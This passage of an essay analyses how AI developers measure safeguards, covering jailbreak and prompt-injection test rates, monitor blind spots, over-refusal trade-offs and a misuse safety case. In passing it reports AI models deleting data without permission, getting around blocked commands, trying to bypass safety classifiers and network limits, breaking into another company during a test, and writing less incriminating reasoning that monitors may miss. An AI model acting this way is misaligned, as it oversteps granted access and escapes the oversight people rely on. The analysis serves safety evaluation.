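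| Refusal training, biology | Synthetic, red-team and real prompts | Not given | 0.2% of severe requests, 3.0% of dual-use ones | 2.2% | Not given |
| Refusal training, jailbreaks | Attacks that AI models wrote to beat earlier GPT models | Not given | 1.7% to 8.5%, depending on the category | Not tested | 95% intervals, such as 5.6% to 11.6% for cyberattacks |
| Safeguarded model, biology (SecureBio's test) | Requests chosen by SecureBio | Not given | 17.1% | 4.7% | Not given |
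| Resistance to prompt injection (Gray Swan's test) | Attacks collected in public contests | 1,810 | 8.5% within 15 attempts | Not tested | Not given |
| Model with safeguards (four outside firms) | Attacks adapted to the safeguards' responses | Not given | No serious jailbreak found | Not tested | No rate to estimate |

The widths of the jailbreak intervals imply about 350 to 400 prompts in each category. None of these tests has an alarm threshold in the usual sense. The closest equivalent is a stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

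### Why results for the same model differ

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a miss rate several times higher than OpenAI did. OpenAI counts a miss when an answer breaks its policy, while SecureBio counts one when the model doesn't refuse a request that SecureBio thinks it should. A harmless partial answer could therefore count as a miss for SecureBio but not for OpenAI. SecureBio may also have chosen harder requests, and the published figures don't show how much of the gap each difference explains.

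In both tests, Astra missed fewer harmful requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but refused more harmless ones. In SecureBio's test, the miss rate fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, and the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%.

The jailbreak results show a much larger improvement, but the way OpenAI collected the prompts exaggerates it. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the jailbreaks seeking the most severe biological help, and Astra refused 98.2%. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the older model, the older model fails on all of them and the newer one on 10%, even though the two are equally robust. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores do not represent real traffic. For the same reason, Astra's score is weak evidence of how it will handle attacks developed against it.

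OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data, which is similar to holding out a whole dataset. But the card combines the two halves into one figure per category. If every successful cyberattack prompt came from the unfamiliar attacker, that attacker's success rate would be about 17%, compared with the combined figure of 8.5%.

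The card also describes attackers that adapt over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every one of a set number of attempts. This is closer to what a determined user would do. The number of attempts matters a great deal, as the prompt injection results show. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual queries, so 0.21% succeeded. In Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time. That implies an average success rate of at least 0.57% per attempt (8.5% divided by 15), so Gray Swan's attacks were also more effective individually.

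The four outside firms searched for jailbreaks that enabled forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. They found none, but this is reassuring only in proportion to their effort, and the card does not give the hours they spent. OpenAI's own search found new techniques that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then added mitigations. OpenAI says that any such model probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and that it aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

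### Changes to the model and the safeguards around it

A monitor that worked on one model can fail on a new one. OpenAI retrains and retunes its activation classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A change of model can also affect monitors that read text.

To compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on realistic work, OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor judged each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's contains less incriminating information. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra was less than half its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models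 could have misbehaved equally often.

Other tests make it unlikely that weaker detection explains the whole improvement. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The attempts were visible in the models' actions. OpenAI treats the simulation mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers do different work.

OpenAI also tries to "decorrelate" its safeguards, so that they don't fail together, by training the model's refusals of biological requests separately from the classifiers that screen those requests. This is a sensible precaution, but as with Knight and Leveson's programs, it does not guarantee independent failures. OpenAI does evaluate its two-stage misuse monitor as a whole, with a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and a slower model that judges only those.

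In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In a separate announcement before Astra's release, OpenAI said that retrospective testing led it to believe its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. Like Cruise's statement about its updated cars, this claim concerns a known case.

### Fewer alarms at Anthropic

Miss rates and false positive rates have to appear together because a change can improve one and worsen the other. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on cybersecurity tests of the company's coding tool, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more harmless ones.

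Anthropic announced that the classifiers for Claude Opus 5 would trigger 85% less often. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the share of tasks on the FrontierBench benchmark that triggered them fell from 42% to 5%. Since nearly all requests to most services are harmless, such a drop must come mostly from fewer false alarms. It does not show whether the classifiers still catch attacks. In the earlier example of a million requests, cutting the 10,000 or so alarms by 85% would leave about 1,500, and those could include all 100 harmful requests or none of them.

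Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught the model trying to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Unlike most test results, this rate comes from actual use. However, it counts only the attempts that the monitoring caught, and it could still mean almost 100,000 caught attempts per billion completions.

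### From evasion time to expected harm

None of these figures measures expected harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could estimate it. The case concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. The developer has to show that the assistant adds no more than a threshold T to expected annual harm.

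Published safety assessments measure the time needed to evade the safeguards instead of a miss rate. Suppose a safeguard misses 1% of attack prompts, and each prompt takes five minutes to write and check. If successes are independent, an attacker needs about 100 prompts, or eight hours, for each harmful answer. But if the prompt that works is a universal jailbreak, the attacker spends eight hours once and then gets every later answer with almost no extra work. Both situations can have the same miss rate, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart.

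The measurement has three steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Paid testers, called a red team, try to get the assistant to fulfil the requests. The developer records how many each tester completes over time, and grades each answer by how helpful it is compared with the unprotected model's answer.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

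The result is E(r), the time a person needs to evade the safeguards for r requests. To convert it into harm, the developer also needs estimates from experts and from tests of the unprotected model. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people persist, and p(t) the probability of success after time t. The expected annual damage is

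R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the case with no assistant contains the success probability for the unprotected one, which appears to be a misprint.)

Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing people down. If a novice makes Q requests a day with the unprotected assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, so

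p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

For example, suppose novices make ten attempts a year, giving up after 20 days in half of them and after 60 days in the other half, and a successful attack causes $1 billion of damage. Suppose also that each day of useful work with the assistant requires two more days of evading safeguards. In 60 days, a novice then makes only as much progress as they would in 20 days without the safeguards.

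| | Success within 20 days | Success within 60 days | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | $30 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 5% | $300 million |
| Safeguarded assistant | 0.2% | 1% | $60 million |

The safeguarded assistant adds $30 million a year in expected damage, which would be acceptable if T were $50 million. If someone then publishes a better jailbreak that halves the evasion time, novices who persist for 60 days make 30 days' progress, and those who persist for 20 days make 10 days' progress. If these correspond to success probabilities of 2% and 0.4%, the expected damage rises to $120 million a year, of which the assistant adds $90 million.

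The experts' estimates matter as much as the measured evasion time. If there were 20 attempts a year instead of 10, the original safeguarded assistant would add $60 million and fail the test. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none, and propose choosing pessimistic values where there is little evidence.

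### The assumptions behind the estimate

The safety case assumes that the red team's requests represent those of real attackers, and it supports this assumption with expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues suggest that, when there are many routes to harm, testers try tasks that are unusually easy to get past the safeguards. If testers fail at these, attackers should fail at harder ones. A developer would still have to show that the chosen tasks are the easiest, which is difficult for attacks nobody has invented yet.

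The testers also have to represent the attackers. The safety case requires them to be well paid, more skilled on average than novices, and at least as well informed. But a group that meets this average may still include no exceptional people. If none of 20 testers finds a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar people who could find one is 14%. After release, thousands of people may try, and one who succeeds can share the method with everyone else.

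For this reason, the hypothetical developer keeps testing throughout deployment, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and retrains the model and classifiers on new jailbreaks every 24 hours. Because the safeguards change daily, measurements made before release soon become outdated, and the safety case relies on continuous testing to address this.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden collapse, in which a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. With their example parameters, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attacks take a long time to prepare. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying the problem. This promise keeps risk below the threshold only if the developer learns of the jailbreak within two months, and attackers could keep it secret for longer. The argument also fails for harms that take only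 a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

The red team attacks refusal training and the input and output classifiers together, so the case does not have to assume that these main layers fail independently. Bans are an exception because a separate team measures them. Adding the two teams' times could overstate the difficulty for an attacker who is good at both jailbreaking and evading identity checks.

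The model also assumes that attempts are independent. This matters little for average damage, because expected damage adds up the same way whether attempts succeed separately or together. It matters more for the chance of a disastrous year, because one shared jailbreak can help several attackers at once.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the British defence laboratory Dstl, offer assurance templates for keeping track of such doubts. They call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*. A rebutting defeater, such as a working jailbreak, is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater, such as a test set that contains only English, weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. A developer who writes both kinds into the safety case must either answer them or leave them visibly unanswered.

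### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (2022), *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any fault, because a system's specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. The Cruise car's pull-over is a good example.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tests the system in each known hazardous scenario and shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long road trials and randomised simulation, and provide evidence that those still undiscovered pose little enough risk. Newly found hazards join the known group, and monitoring continues after the cars go on sale.

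This division also applies well to language models. Regression tests on old jailbreaks provide evidence about known hazards. Developers can search for unknown hazards through red-teaming, bounties and attackers that were not used in training. A developer who reports only a high score on old jailbreaks has left out the evidence about unknown hazards that the standard would also require.

The statistical part carries over less well. Road trials can sample the conditions in which a car will operate, so they can reveal hazards nobody has listed. Ordinary chatbot traffic can do the same for accidental harm, but it provides little evidence about attackers, who choose their inputs to defeat the safeguards. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a vehicle's functions, although it includes foreseeable misuse by ordinary drivers.

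Publishing a jailbreak immediately makes it more common, whereas finding that a car misjudges a person lying in the road doesn't make people lie in the road more often. A language-model developer therefore has to repair a known hazard much faster than a carmaker does.

### Numerical failure-rate targets

Clymer and colleagues favour a numerical risk limit, mainly because a developer who has set T in advance knows when a new jailbreak requires action. Outsiders can also use the number to check whether a developer has quietly accepted more risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on what a model can do, because risk is what people care about.

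But Koessler and colleagues also think risk is currently too hard to estimate reliably. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability limits, and basing decisions mainly on the capability limits. OpenAI's practice is similar. The Astra card gives numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the score of an 80th-percentile expert on a biology test, but the company's leadership judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group.

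Littlewood and Strigini's work on critical software supports a stronger objection, that a developer who must claim a very low failure rate will have to rely partly on assumptions if testing cannot demonstrate it. Bloomfield and colleagues say that methods for calculating confidence in a whole safety argument are a research topic, and they expect qualitative judgement in many situations. Clymer and colleagues also see a danger in very pessimistic assumptions, which could raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

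These objections are strong against a single target for catastrophic harm, where a guess about the number of attackers can decide the result. They are much weaker against targets for things a developer can measure, such as the false positive rate on recent traffic, the hours a skilled red team needs to find a universal jailbreak, and the days it takes to fix a jailbreak after it is discovered. An outside tester could check each of these, provided the developer also publishes the source of the test inputs, the sample size and the results for the worst category.
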